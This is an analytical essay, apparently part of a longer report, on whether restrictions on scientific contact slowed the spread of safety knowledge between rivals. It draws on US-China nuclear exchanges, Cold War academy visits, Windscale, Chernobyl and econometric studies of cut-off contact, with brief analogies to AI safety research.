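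The officials had reasonable grounds, however, because shock-wave physics and computer modelling are central to warhead design, and most of the Chinese list would have improved the laboratory's science whether or not it made any weapon safer. Hu Side, a former head of the laboratory, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear materials and related subjects. Hu wanted cooperation in basic science, partly because it would improve China's science base more cheaply. China would have received most of the capability gain from such an exchange, while the safety gain depended on the two sides eventually reaching a subject they had not yet discussed in detail.

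China imposed limits as well. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint experiment to record the vibrations from mining, so that monitors of a nuclear test ban would not mistake mine blasts for bombs. China's weapons laboratory said the work was outside its scope. China's test-site institute declined because the data might help outsiders work out the size of past Chinese explosions. As of June 1998 the military authorities had not allowed the institute to do any joint work with the Americans.

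The narrower programme still had some results. In August 1997 American scientists held a workshop in Beijing on how weapons laboratories help a government decide which nuclear exports to control. Eighteen people travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. One Chinese representative said afterwards that they now understood how the American government, laboratories and experts worked together, and that China's weapons laboratory needed a similar role. Prindle reports that the American embassy valued the workshop as its "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear establishment.

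The largest project was a week-long demonstration at the civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998. It showed Chinese officials and industry managers how to combine locks, alarms, measurements and accounts in one system for protecting nuclear material. The Chinese supplied a vault-type room, the material and the measuring instruments, while the Americans supplied sensors, a computer to control entry and alarms, and accounting software. Beforehand, scientists from both sides had exchanged visits and worked together in person on the specifications. Most of the equipment was not especially secret, and the difficult part was the tacit knowledge of how to fit it together.

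### The Cox report

The programme ended within a year. In 1998 a select committee of the House of Representatives, led by Christopher Cox, began investigating American satellite companies that launched on Chinese rockets. In October it widened the inquiry to security at the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China held detailed information about the W88, an American submarine missile warhead, and some information about six other American warheads.

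The committee's classified report of January 1999 concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons and could use parts of it in its next long-range missiles. In March *The New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had dismissed a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee, for serious security violations.

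Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. They accused him of moving large amounts of restricted data to an easily accessible computer, and persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement. He pleaded guilty to one felony count, and the judge apologised when releasing him. Hecker thinks the single count understates years of "egregious security violations". But he says the allegations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos remain unproven nearly thirty years later.

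Hecker also relies on two reviews of the Cox report. Scholars at Stanford found that some of its important facts were wrong and some of its conclusions unwarranted. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed with the report that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, and that this had probably sped up parts of China's later weapons development. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. Klaus Fuchs's documents had helped Soviet designers in a similar way. The panel saw no sign yet of stolen data in the weapons China had deployed.

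So the espionage was probably real and useful to China, and the dispute is mostly about how useful it was and where the information came from. The dates are evidence against blaming the formal exchange programme, since the informant came forward in 1995 and the programme held its first workshops in 1996. Information could have leaked during earlier, looser visits, though Hecker says that hosts took care to keep Chinese visitors away from classified material. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, says that contacts under the programme were subject to elaborate controls from the start. Livermore was defending its own conduct, but Prindle had described the same close supervision before the scandal broke.

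The Jeremiah panel urged the government to assess laboratory contacts separately, because they might help improve safety and prevent unauthorised use. Hecker says the government, and Congress in particular, ignored this advice. American agencies strongly discouraged contact with the Chinese. China's government went further and cut off all dealings with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years.

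The Chinese had reasons beyond diplomacy. Hu told Hecker that the report had humiliated the scientists who built China's weapons, because the Chinese public believed their achievements were stolen. When the Americans tried to restart the exchanges in 2003, General Qian Shaojun, then in charge of China's weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration would agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The weapons laboratories never resumed the programme. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that the physicist Hui Zhang was still arguing that they should, starting with less sensitive work.

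### What the two countries revived

The United States and China later resumed contact on civilian nuclear security. In 2005 they held a second demonstration at the same Beijing institute of how to protect nuclear material. Before the 2008 Olympics they improved physical protection at 11 facilities with radioactive sources and removed thousands of sources from other sites. In 2011 they agreed to set up a nuclear security training centre in Beijing, which opened in 2016. Pregenzer expected its test facilities to resemble Sandia's.

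It is less clear whether any of this reached China's weapons sites. Hecker says the Americans don't know how much the military adopted, because they lost the direct connection. He also writes that the military could learn from China's own civilian institute, and that he believes cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. His belief is plausible, since the civilian and military institutes had worked together on the 1998 demonstration, but he and his colleagues could no longer inspect those sites.

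After moving to Stanford University in 2005, Hecker rebuilt some of the lost contact outside government, working with Chinese weapons scientists he already knew, including Hu. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes the main part of this effort, six workshops between 2014 and 2019. At the first two, participants compared studies of nuclear smuggling, dirty bombs (ordinary explosives used to spread radioactive material), and nuclear forensics (tracing material to its source). At the next two, younger specialists from both countries planned dirty-bomb attacks on a fictional city and tested which arrangements of radiation detectors would stop them. The last two dealt with North Korea, including how inspectors might verify that it was giving up its weapons.

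All six meetings took place in Beijing. Hecker says China severely restricted foreign travel for the Chinese participants after 2013, although Stanford could still host some senior colleagues. The restrictions moved the meetings but didn't stop them, because the Americans could still travel. A two-day workshop is a poor replacement for the months that earlier Chinese trainees had spent in American laboratories.

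The organisers also largely avoided American concerns about leaking technology by concentrating on defining threats and comparing responses, and staying away from the detailed design of security equipment. They argued that China could by then build whatever equipment it wanted, but might lack a shared view of the threat. Hecker recalls that his Chinese colleagues at first dismissed nuclear terrorism as a foreign problem, and that it took several visits and meetings to persuade them otherwise before the Olympics. A published paper could have contained the same facts, but would probably have been easier to ignore.

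Brandt and Hecker admit that success is hard to measure. Their evidence is good attendance, the range of Chinese organisations that took part and frequent Chinese support for continuing. This suggests participants found the meetings worthwhile, but it doesn't establish that any nuclear site became safer. The pandemic stopped the programme in early 2020. Strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security as well, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that held unofficial talks at the Beijing centre in July 2026.

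### What they lost

The discussions most closely related to the weapons did not resume. In Hecker's account, the two sides had only begun to talk about weapon safety and how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. The Americans also lost one of their few sources of information about China's weapons programme.

China's weapons scientists had also been working with Russia's weapons institutes since the early 1990s, and a letter from the head of the Chinese laboratory shows that they were still doing so in 2020. Hecker concludes from Russian public sources that this cooperation dealt mainly with science relevant to nuclear weapons, not with the security, safety and export-control subjects that the Americans had tried to pursue. China also invested heavily at home. Hecker judges that it now competes with the United States in most of the technologies for maintaining weapons without testing them, and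 its arsenal may have reached 600 warheads.

The break ended the Chinese weapons complex's contact with Americans, which was mostly about safety and security, but not its contact with Russians, which was mostly about capability. This is some evidence that a restriction can slow the spread of safety knowledge more than the spread of capability knowledge, but it is incomplete because nobody outside China knows how safe its warheads are. China could also improve safety on its own. It said it had demonstrated insensitive high explosives in a July 1996 test, without American help on weapon design.

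### Rockets, and other help that went too far

The satellite cases that started the Cox inquiry are the best evidence for restriction. Loral and Hughes, two American companies, had satellites launched on Chinese rockets, and their engineers helped investigate failed launches. For the customers, this was ordinary safety work, because a failed launch can destroy an expensive satellite and kill people on the ground, and everyone benefits from finding the fault.

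But satellite launchers and long-range missiles use much of the same technology. Hecker reports a later, unattributed judgement that Loral had committed a serious export-control violation and that China had gained "significant benefit" in the reliability of its launchers and, by extension, in missile guidance. The government charged Loral and Hughes with breaking arms-export rules. Loral settled for $14 million in 2002, and Hughes paid $32 million.

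These cases don't contradict Ding's theory about when governments share, but they do challenge the policy that readers might draw from it, that engineers who know and trust each other should be free to exchange safety knowledge. The satellite engineers had a shared problem and regular contact, as the theory requires, which probably made the leak easier. Greater reliability makes a satellite launch safer but also makes a missile more capable, so no one could have passed on only the safety improvement. A coded lock, by contrast, doesn't make a warhead more powerful or accurate, although a government that trusts its locks might feel able to spread its weapons more widely.

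Safety can also be a cover for improving weapons. During the 1994 visit to Mianyang, Chinese scientists told the Americans they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their warheads safer. China carried out a test that same week without telling its guests. Hecker cites later research by Hui Zhang, the physicist who had called for renewed exchanges, which found that this test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads and helped China eventually put several warheads on one missile. The Chinese scientists may have been sincere, since the 1996 test did include a safety improvement. An American official who accepted their explanation would still have missed a large gain in capability.

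Hecker's account gives another reason for restriction, though he doesn't intend it to. He believes that the Chinese visitors cared less about particular American secrets than about how American laboratories recruited people, ran experiments and checked computer models. Knowing how to run a good laboratory remains useful after information about a specific weapon has gone out of date. He offers this to rebut the claim that China advanced mainly by theft. Yet if he is right, long visits passed on the tacit knowledge that makes a weapons programme strong, and no rule against disclosing secrets would have stopped it. The safeguards trainees and the future weapons scientists both learned by spending time in good laboratories.

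The usual compromise is to limit the subjects under discussion, as the State Department did in 1994. This seems to have worked for protecting nuclear material, where both countries had the same goal and the knowledge was of little use for warheads. It didn't work for weapon safety, because discussion of the permitted subjects never led to discussion of weapon safety.

### One country's decisions

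Of Ding's four cases, the Soviet one is enough to show that rivals sometimes share safety technology despite political hostility. Together, the cases reasonably support the claim that sharing complex devices takes more contact than sharing simple ones, but they can't establish how much of the difference between the cases contact explains.

Russia and China are the most useful pair to compare because both decisions concerned complex methods in the 1990s. Russia had regular contact with the Americans and received help, while China had restricted contact and received none. But the two countries differed in other ways. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, Russia's weapons scientists were short of money, and Americans feared that its nuclear material would go missing. Russia also had less to learn than China did. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests to China's 45 or so, and Hecker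 says that the Americans dealt with the Russians as peers but knew that China would gain more from any exchange. A government that cared only about not strengthening a weaker rival would have made the same two decisions, regardless of the engineers' relationships.

Contact may also result from the decision about whether to share. In Ding's theory, regular meetings between engineers make sharing possible. In Hecker's account, officials worried about Chinese espionage limited what the engineers could discuss, which caused the relationships to fade. The same worry could have prevented both the contact and the sharing. A case in which contact changed but politics did not would help separate their effects.

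China after 1999 offers a fairly close comparison, because the Chinese and American governments were involved with both civilian and military institutes, but contact resumed mainly with the civilian ones. Security visibly improved at civilian sites, while Americans could no longer tell what was happening at most military sites. However, the military subjects were more sensitive from the start, and the lack of information about military sites doesn't show that they failed to improve.

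The United States was also the sending country in all four cases. It usually had the more advanced safety technology, public debate about its weapons, and laws that restricted what its scientists could say. Another supplier might behave differently. If Russia gave China PALs in the early 1990s, as Los Alamos suspected, it did so within a few years of renewed contact between Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories. That would fit the theory, but the evidence for the transfer is an American guess.

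The interviews have a weakness too, because people who spent years building an exchange are likely to remember it as important. Archives help because they record what officials argued at the time, but those on nuclear weapons are far from complete, especially for China and Pakistan.

Ding set out to explain whether the United States shared a device, not how soon the recipient used it or whether it prevented an accident. The four cases include no measure of the safety lag in months, and no comparison with the lag for a weapons capability over the same period. Measuring the effect of lost contact requires many more scientists than the few hundred who took part in these exchanges, and a break in contact unrelated to how dangerous their subject was.

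## Cold War scientific exchanges and accident knowledge

Most scientific contact between the United States and the Soviet Union took place outside the weapons laboratories. It was based on an agreement about exchanges in culture, technology and education, which William Lacy and Georgy Zarubin signed for the two governments in January 1958. The Lacy-Zarubin agreement covered ballet companies and students as well as scientists, and it left the two national academies of sciences to arrange their own programme.

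### How the exchanges worked

The American and Soviet academies signed their first agreement in July 1959. Its text appears in the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004). Over two years, each academy would send about 20 prominent scientists to lecture and see research in progress. Another 18 Soviet and 17 American scientists could visit for a month each, and six from each country could stay for five or six months. Each of these places was assigned to a subject. The Soviet academy wanted automatic control, information theory and metallurgy, among others, while the Americans wanted solar physics, the study of lakes and the conditioned reflexes of primates. Both wanted to learn about cancer and influenza.

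The sending academy had to say at least three months ahead what its visitors were interested in and which institutions they hoped to see, which gave officials in both countries time to object. Soviet intelligence agencies routinely screened Soviet nominees. Travellers had to report on what they had seen, and a poor report may have hurt their chances of going again. The Soviet Union also refused to let many scientists emigrate. Soviet academy officials often explained that these scientists had once had access to state secrets, but the government had no rule on how long they had to wait after their access ended, so they could be kept from leaving indefinitely.

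American officials used visas in a similar way. They barred Soviet visitors from particular laboratories, limited what Americans could discuss with them, and sometimes refused visas altogether. According to the National Research Council, some would-be hosts argued, with little success, that the United States would clearly gain from a visit because the American work was already in print and the Soviet work was largely unknown.

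Export rules could have the same effect as a visa refusal. In 1980, when Cornell University was expecting an electrical engineer from Eastern Europe, the Commerce Department warned the university that it would have to guarantee that the visitor learned nothing that was not already public. According to Physics Today, Cornell thought this would be hard to enforce and unfair to the guest, and withdrew the invitation.

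The academy programme grew to 167 person-months of visits a year in each direction by the mid-1970s, then fell to 50 in the early 1980s. The National Research Council attributes the fall to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation, which paid for the American side. Politics affected the workshops more. In 1980, after the Soviet government exiled the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov to the city of Gorky, the American academy suspended joint workshops and did not resume them until 1985. It let individual visits continue, and it exempted a new series of closed meetings on arms control because it considered them too important to stop. An institution that restricts contact can therefore make an exception for safety, although the academy had imposed this restriction itself and didn't need anyone's permission to make one.

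### Who gained

The terms favoured the Soviet side in some respects. Byrnes writes in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* that the American organisers learned too late that their partner for exchanging junior scholars was the ministry that ran Soviet universities. The ministry had no influence over the Academy of Sciences, whose institutes did most Soviet research. Young Soviet scholars could therefore work in the American universities where much of the best research took place, while young Americans had no equivalent access. Byrnes also cites a Harris poll of December 1963 in which 69% of Americans approved of exchanging young scholars but only 34% favoured exchanging scientists and engineers.

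In 1977 a panel under the economist Carl Kaysen reviewed the academy programme and surveyed more than 100 American participants. It concluded that the United States had gained substantially in science, and had gained even more from being able to keep up with Soviet research and bring Soviet scientists into the international community. It also thought the Americans had probably taught more than they had learned. The panel was not very worried about leaks of sensitive technology, since the programme dealt mainly with basic research.

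The American academy appointed this panel to review its own programme, which is a reason for caution. But American agencies, Congress and others carried out more than 25 reviews of scientific cooperation in the 1970s and early 1980s, and they mostly agreed. They found the exchanges most useful where the two countries were about equally good, as in mathematics and theoretical physics. They also found that little militarily sensitive know-how had leaked, largely because there had been little cooperation in militarily important fields. Supporters of exchange can cite this finding as evidence that the programmes did little harm, and supporters of restrictions can reply that this was partly because governments had kept the most sensitive subjects out.

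None of these reviews addressed whether safety knowledge had passed between countries. The academies' subject lists included a lot of medicine but almost nothing about industrial accidents or reactor safety.

### The San Diego papers

By 1982 American intelligence agencies had concluded that the Soviet Union was using open science to arm itself. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) listed illegal trade as well as legal routes, including conferences and student and scientific exchanges. An intelligence assessment that the Congressional Research Service (1982) reproduced for Congress called the Soviet effort "massive, well planned, and well managed".

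That August an engineering society held a conference in San Diego on laser communications and infrared optics. The night before it opened, the Commerce Department sent a telegram warning that some of the talks might break export rules. The next morning, according to Physics Today's *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology* (1983), Defense Department representatives called speakers one by one to a hotel room and asked whether the department had sponsored their work and whether they had cleared their papers. One engineer said that nobody had told him to withdraw, but that thinking about the penalties had scared him into doing so.

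By that count, speakers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers. A press report at the time, *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*, gave a lower figure of more than 90 out of about 500. It also quoted Sakai, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts, who said his unclassified papers on the atmosphere contained only published information and the results of his own experiment.

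Six months later, the speakers at a session in New Orleans on military uses of optical fibres withdrew their papers after the Army called one of the papers sensitive. In the exhibition hall nearby, Hughes Aircraft continued to display an optical-fibre guidance system that might suit an Army anti-tank missile. A Soviet visitor seems unlikely to have learned more from the talks than from the display.

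Restrictions on information soon led to restrictions on people, because organisers found it easier to exclude foreigners than to withdraw papers. A later National Academies report lists at least four technical courses and conferences between March 1983 and June 1984 that were open only to American citizens or closed to foreigners.

### The Corson report

The National Academies had already asked a panel under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell, to find out how much technology the Soviet Union was getting from American science. The panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), appeared a month after the San Diego conference. The whole panel had received secret briefings from the intelligence agencies, and six members had seen more sensitive material.

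The panel agreed that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American military technology. Intelligence officials told the panel that Soviet and East European intelligence services had obtained about 70% of the militarily significant part, by open and secret methods. They said most of the rest came from legal purchases, publications and other Soviet organisations. Scientists and students accounted for only "a small percentage". The agencies could not name a case in which information from an American university had damaged national security. They did know of visitors who had strayed from their agreed subject, spent suspicious amounts of time in libraries or tried to evade limits on their travel, and one or two who had clearly broken the law.

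There was less evidence than these conclusions may suggest. The agencies had only begun to study the problem systematically in late 1981 and had not sorted incidents by source. To prove that a leak mattered, an analyst would have to trace information from an American laboratory to a Soviet one and then into a particular weapon. The panel acknowledged that readers could interpret its failure to find harm in different ways.

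The panel and the agencies agreed on the share of past leaks that came from universities but disagreed about the future. The agencies saw a clear trend towards universities, arguing that Soviet collectors would turn to research institutions as the government closed other routes, and that universities were moving closer to manufacturing technology. The panel thought it was too early to judge. It pointed out that other routes were still wide open, and that the military benefits of basic science would take a long time to arrive and might come from other countries anyway.

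The agencies worried most about detailed experimental know-how, which visitors pick up by taking part in research during long stays. The British laser builders could get this kind of tacit knowledge only from people with a working laser. The panel was closer to the agencies on this subject than the public dispute suggested. It shared their concern and accepted that the government might sometimes bar particular foreigners from a sensitive project, though not from the campus.

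Opponents of the exchanges had at least one troubling example. In 1977 Sergei Gubin, from a Moscow institute known for training military researchers, studied fuel-air explosives at the University of Michigan under a professor who advised the US Navy on them. He then went home and continued to work on fuel-air weapons. His later work doesn't show how much he learned in Michigan, but an official would have had an understandable reason to refuse him a visa.

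The panel proposed that the government restrict university research only if it passed four tests. The field had to be moving fast from basic science to application. It had to have direct military uses, or involve production techniques with both civilian and military uses. A transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit soon. And the United States had to be the only source, apart from friendly countries with equally good controls. Physics Today's 1983 article shows that the Defense Department already counted some uses of artificial intelligence, such as target planning and code-breaking, among its highly sensitive technologies. Much of today's AI research would pass the first two tests, but it would often fail the last because Chinese laboratories publish a great deal.

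### What the Soviet files showed

The best later evidence came from a KGB officer, codenamed Farewell, who gave Western governments internal Soviet records in 1981. *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987), from another National Academies panel, reviewed those records. From 1976 to 1980, the Soviet programme fully met more than 3,500 specific requests for Western equipment and documents. American intelligence analysts estimated that stolen material shortened some advanced Soviet weapons research by up to two years and some early-stage research by up to five.

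This loss was much larger than the one Corson's panel had found in universities, but most of it occurred through other routes. The 1987 panel judged espionage the most important route and noted that export controls do little to stop it. About 70% of the Western items the Soviet Union acquired were already under export control, and that share stayed about the same in the early 1980s, after the West had tightened its rules. The panel also warned that Soviet officials may have exaggerated their successes to please their superiors.

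Despite all this, the panel thought that the Soviet Union was still five to ten years behind in most technologies with both civilian and military uses, and was not catching up. One reason it gave, which fits the argument about tacit knowledge, was that American companies that set up factories abroad found it slow and difficult to reproduce their own products, even with complete access to their own methods. A Soviet engineer with a stolen chip had much less to go on. Limits on contact may therefore have helped preserve the American lead by keeping know-how away from people who already had the hardware. The weaknesses of Soviet industry could also explain the lead, and the panel had no way to separate the two explanations.

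### The 1985 directive

The White House took three years to settle the dispute. The first interagency group met up to three times a week and wrote seven drafts without agreeing on any. In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary work and industrial development.

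A White House (1985) directive stated that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security required control, the government would normally have to classify the work. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed this as a milestone in a debate that had started in 1976. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, however, argued that the directive and its covering memorandum left a loophole. The directive did make an exception for existing statutes, which include the export control laws.

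NSDD-189 is the policy behind today's fundamental research exclusion. It settled much about what American scientists could publish but gave nobody a right to a visa, so a Soviet scientist could read the results of fundamental research and still be unable to visit the people who had produced them.

### Heat stored in graphite

The most damaging restriction in a nuclear accident may have been one between allies. *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (Hampshire, 2025) recounts how the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended American nuclear collaboration with Britain and Canada. Britain then built two reactors at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, to make plutonium for bombs. In October 1957 one of them caught fire and spread radioactive material across Britain and parts of Europe.

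Each reactor was a large block of graphite with channels for uranium fuel. Neutrons from the fuel knock atoms in the graphite out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy, which can build up and escape suddenly as heat. Operators can prevent this by warming the graphite on purpose, so that the atoms settle back and release their energy gradually. This is called a Wigner release, after the physicist Eugene Wigner, who had predicted the effect while working on the American bomb. The Windscale operators started a Wigner release on 7 October and carried out another the next day. The temperature was still rising on 10 October. They turned up the cooling fans, which fed air to a fire that had probably been burning for two days.

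The 1946 Act kept American reactor data from Britain. During the war only one British scientist, James Chadwick, had seen the American reactors. Afterwards the Americans let a single British official, Lord Portal, visit their plutonium plant at Hanford. He wasn't a scientist and brought back little of use. British engineers had little experience of graphite under neutron bombardment, and an unexplained rise in temperature in the second Windscale reactor surprised them.

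It is much less clear that the missing data caused the fire. American scientists had warned that stored energy could start one. By 1957 the Windscale staff had been doing Wigner releases for years and knew that the energy was getting harder to remove. To make tritium for a bomb test before a possible test ban, managers had also loaded the reactor with more flammable materials and cut back the cooling fins on the fuel, despite warnings from their own technical staff. These changes moved the hottest parts of the core away from the thermometers. The British could have learned more about graphite from American records, but not where this altered core was hottest. Hampshire blames the stored heat and human error, and does not mention any withheld data.

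Classification was therefore partly to blame, and production pressure probably more so. Travel limits mattered mainly because they enforced classification, since a British engineer who spent six months at Hanford would have seen things that the Act made secret. The Act failed to stop Britain from acquiring the capability it was meant to protect. The first Windscale reactor was running by 1950, but Britain lacked much of the American experience of operating reactors.

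Some safety knowledge still got through. Filters on the Windscale chimneys trapped about 95% of the radioactive dust. Engineers had mocked them as the folly of Sir John Cockcroft, the physicist who ordered them late in construction. Cockcroft is said to have acted partly on a report that uranium oxide had turned up near an American reactor at Oak Ridge. Someone can pass on a warning like that in one sentence, without training the recipient, so it can spread despite a ban on cooperation.

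After the fire, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had the official account heavily censored because he feared it would spoil his efforts to restore nuclear cooperation with the Americans. But British and American graphite experts held a conference in London in December, just two months after the accident.

### A British laser in Moscow

Fusion research was secret in the early 1950s, but by 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had declassified most of it. In 1968, a group under Lev Artsimovich announced at a conference in Novosibirsk that its T-3 machine had heated a gas to about ten million degrees. The T-3 was a tokamak, which uses magnetic fields to hold hot gas in a ring. Western machines of other designs had done much worse, and many Western scientists suspected that the indirect Soviet measurements were misleading.

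Artsimovich invited a British team from the Culham laboratory to check the result. Their more direct method was to shine a laser through the gas and measure the light that its electrons scattered. Faster electrons spread the light over a wider range of wavelengths, so the spread gives the temperature. In 1969 the team took about five tonnes of equipment to Moscow, set it up with Soviet colleagues and confirmed the result. They published it in *Nature* that November. Princeton converted its main fusion machine into a tokamak, which was running in 1970, and other laboratories followed.

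The Soviet scientists had presented their results openly, but Western scientists didn't trust the results. Permission to travel solved the problem. Without the visit, a Western laboratory would have had to build its own tokamak to check them, which would have taken longer and cost much more. The exchange mainly spread a capability from the Soviet Union to the West, but the same difficulty could arise with safety claims. If a Chinese company publishes a reassuring test of its own model, American researchers may want to run the test themselves before they believe it.

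### Reactor faults that Soviet operators did not know about

Restrictions on foreign contact did little to cause the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, because both the people who had the missing information and the people who most needed it were Soviet.

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water cools the fuel and graphite slows the neutrons. It had two faults that proved disastrous together. Water absorbs some neutrons, so when it boiled away at low power the chain reaction sped up, which boiled more water. Lowering the control rods could also raise the power briefly before reducing it. Each rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbs neutrons, and when a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and increased the power there.

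Soviet specialists had seen both problems before. In 1975 an accident with some of the same causes damaged fuel in an RBMK near Leningrad, but operators at other plants did not get a proper account of it. In 1983 engineers starting up a new reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, measured the control-rod effect. The designers wrote to the other plants and promised changes, but by 1986 the designers had not made those changes and the plants had not added the recommended precautions to their instructions. Nearly all the rods were raised when the Chernobyl operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the power surged.

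Domestic secrecy was a large part of this failure, and complacency was another, since the 1983 letter did go out. Visas had very little to do with it. The 1973 Soviet-American agreement on peaceful uses of atomic energy led to hundreds of exchanges, according to the National Research Council, but it concentrated on fusion, fast breeder reactors and basic physics. More visits under that agreement would probably not have revealed a fault that Soviet designers were slow to explain to their own operators.

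In August 1986, Soviet experts gave the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna a long account of the Chernobyl accident that blamed mainly the operators. The agency's safety advisers at first accepted much of this account. They put more weight on the reactor's design only in 1992, after more Soviet information had come out. Until then, foreign engineers who relied on the official explanation had an incomplete idea of what had gone wrong.

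In May 1989 nuclear operators from East and West met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Its members report incidents to one another and send teams of engineers to review one another's plants. WANO keeps the reviews confidential so that operators can admit mistakes without publishing them. This arrangement required an end to the old secrecy about faults and permission for engineers to travel, because a review team has to watch people at work. It is hard to say how much safer WANO made Soviet-designed reactors, since their owners also modified them after the Chernobyl accident. Nuclear operators had an advantage over AI companies, because they rarely competed for the same customers and each knew that another such accident could close its own plants.

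## Measured effects of cutting or opening contact between scientists

Economists have tried to measure the effect of contact between scientists more precisely than case histories of scientific exchanges can, since those involve few people and a lot of politics. They look for events that suddenly cut off or opened up contact for one group of scientists but not a similar group, then compare how much each group's work changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, so the reliability of an estimate depends on how well the groups match.

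Most of these studies count papers and citations. A citation is a rough sign that an author knew about the cited work. The studies don't measure delays in months, so they are better evidence on whether lost contact matters, and to whom, than on how long it delays the spread of a particular method.

### Cutting off and opening up written work

The largest effects come from the First World War. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied the split between scientists in the Allied countries, such as Britain, France and the United States, and those in the Central Powers, chiefly Germany. Journals from the other side arrived very late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or held them for one side only. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. *Threats to scientific progress*, a shorter account of the research,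 dates the whole interruption from 1914 to 1926.

"Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production" (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures how the First World War affected citations between scientists, using papers published in 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. The share of citations that went to recent work from the enemy camp fell by 22 percentage points, or about 85%, relative to work from home. Citations of the enemy's pre-war papers didn't fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists hadn't seen the newer papers, rather than that they refused to cite the enemy out of patriotism.

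To find out whether losing contact during the First World War harmed research, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had depended on the enemy's best work with fields in the same country that had not. American biochemists, for example, had relied on research from the Central Powers, while American biologists had relied more on research from home. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. The effects also reached technology, as cut-off scientists introduced fewer new terms, such as "magnetron", that later appeared in patents.

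The study tested several other ways the war could have damaged science. More than 6,500 obituaries showed no unusual death rate among the scientists who had relied on foreign work, and the results held without the chemists, many of whom were developing weapons. A bigger difficulty in applying the results today is that the war disrupted journals, conferences and visits at the same time, so the study can't show how much of the loss would have occurred if the journals had arrived on time.

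Secrecy orders cut off written work more selectively. During the Second World War, the US patent office issued more than 11,000 orders forbidding inventors to disclose their inventions or patent them abroad, and it lifted them all at once when the war ended. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that the orders made the inventions harder to sell and harder for others to build on. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) reports from an earlier draft of the paper that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940. The 1940 inventions could have been hidden for up to five years longer, which probably explains part of the gap, but the 1945 inventions may also have been better or more useful in peacetime.

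Gross's work also contains some of the best evidence for restriction. The orders seem to have kept particular sensitive inventions out of public view, although some of the resulting harm fell on domestic companies.

The collapse of communism in Eastern Europe opened contact with the West. *Book Translations as Idea Flows* (Abramitzky and Sin, 2014) uses data on 800,000 translations to compare what formerly communist countries and Western countries translated. Translations from Western languages into the languages of communist countries rose fourfold and quickly reached Western levels, while translations between communist countries' languages fell by two-thirds. The catch-up was strongest in the applied and social sciences, and more complete in the Soviet satellites and the Baltic states than in the rest of the Soviet Union.

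Written knowledge can therefore move quickly once a government stops blocking it. But the collapse of communism also changed what publishers could afford and what readers wanted, so removing the barrier doesn't explain all of the fourfold rise. A translation also isn't evidence that anyone used the book.

### Meeting people whose papers are already available

A cancelled conference provides a cleaner test of personal contact. The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 annual meeting because of Hurricane Isaac. People who had planned to attend could still read one another's work and send emails, so they mainly lost the chance to meet. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2018) compared them with participants in the Midwest Political Science Association's meetings.

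According to Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm*, the comparison implied that the would-be participants should have gone on to write 624 joint papers, but they wrote 548, or 12% fewer. The effect was greatest for people who worked far apart on closely related subjects, a description that would fit an American and a Chinese researcher studying the same safety problem. The main weakness is that joint papers measure learning only indirectly. Some of the political scientists may have written equally good papers alone or with nearby colleagues. One cancelled meeting is also a much smaller loss than years of restricted travel.

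Studies of emigration can show whether published knowledge spreads further when the scientists who produced it move. Ganguli (2014) reports that close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to the United States in the 1990s. *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge* examined whether they brought Soviet science with them, matching papers the emigrants had written in Soviet times with similar control papers. After an author moved to the United States, American citations of that author's old papers rose relative to the control papers. Citations of Soviet-era work also rose in the American cities and fields where the immigrants arrived.

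The papers that gained the most citations included those that American scientists could already get before the emigrants came. If the emigrants had only supplied papers that were unavailable in America, those papers should have gained the most. It seems more likely that the emigrants told their new colleagues which papers were worth reading, or explained how to use them. However, some of the new citations may have been a courtesy to a colleague, and the emigrants may have chosen cities where interest in their field was already growing.

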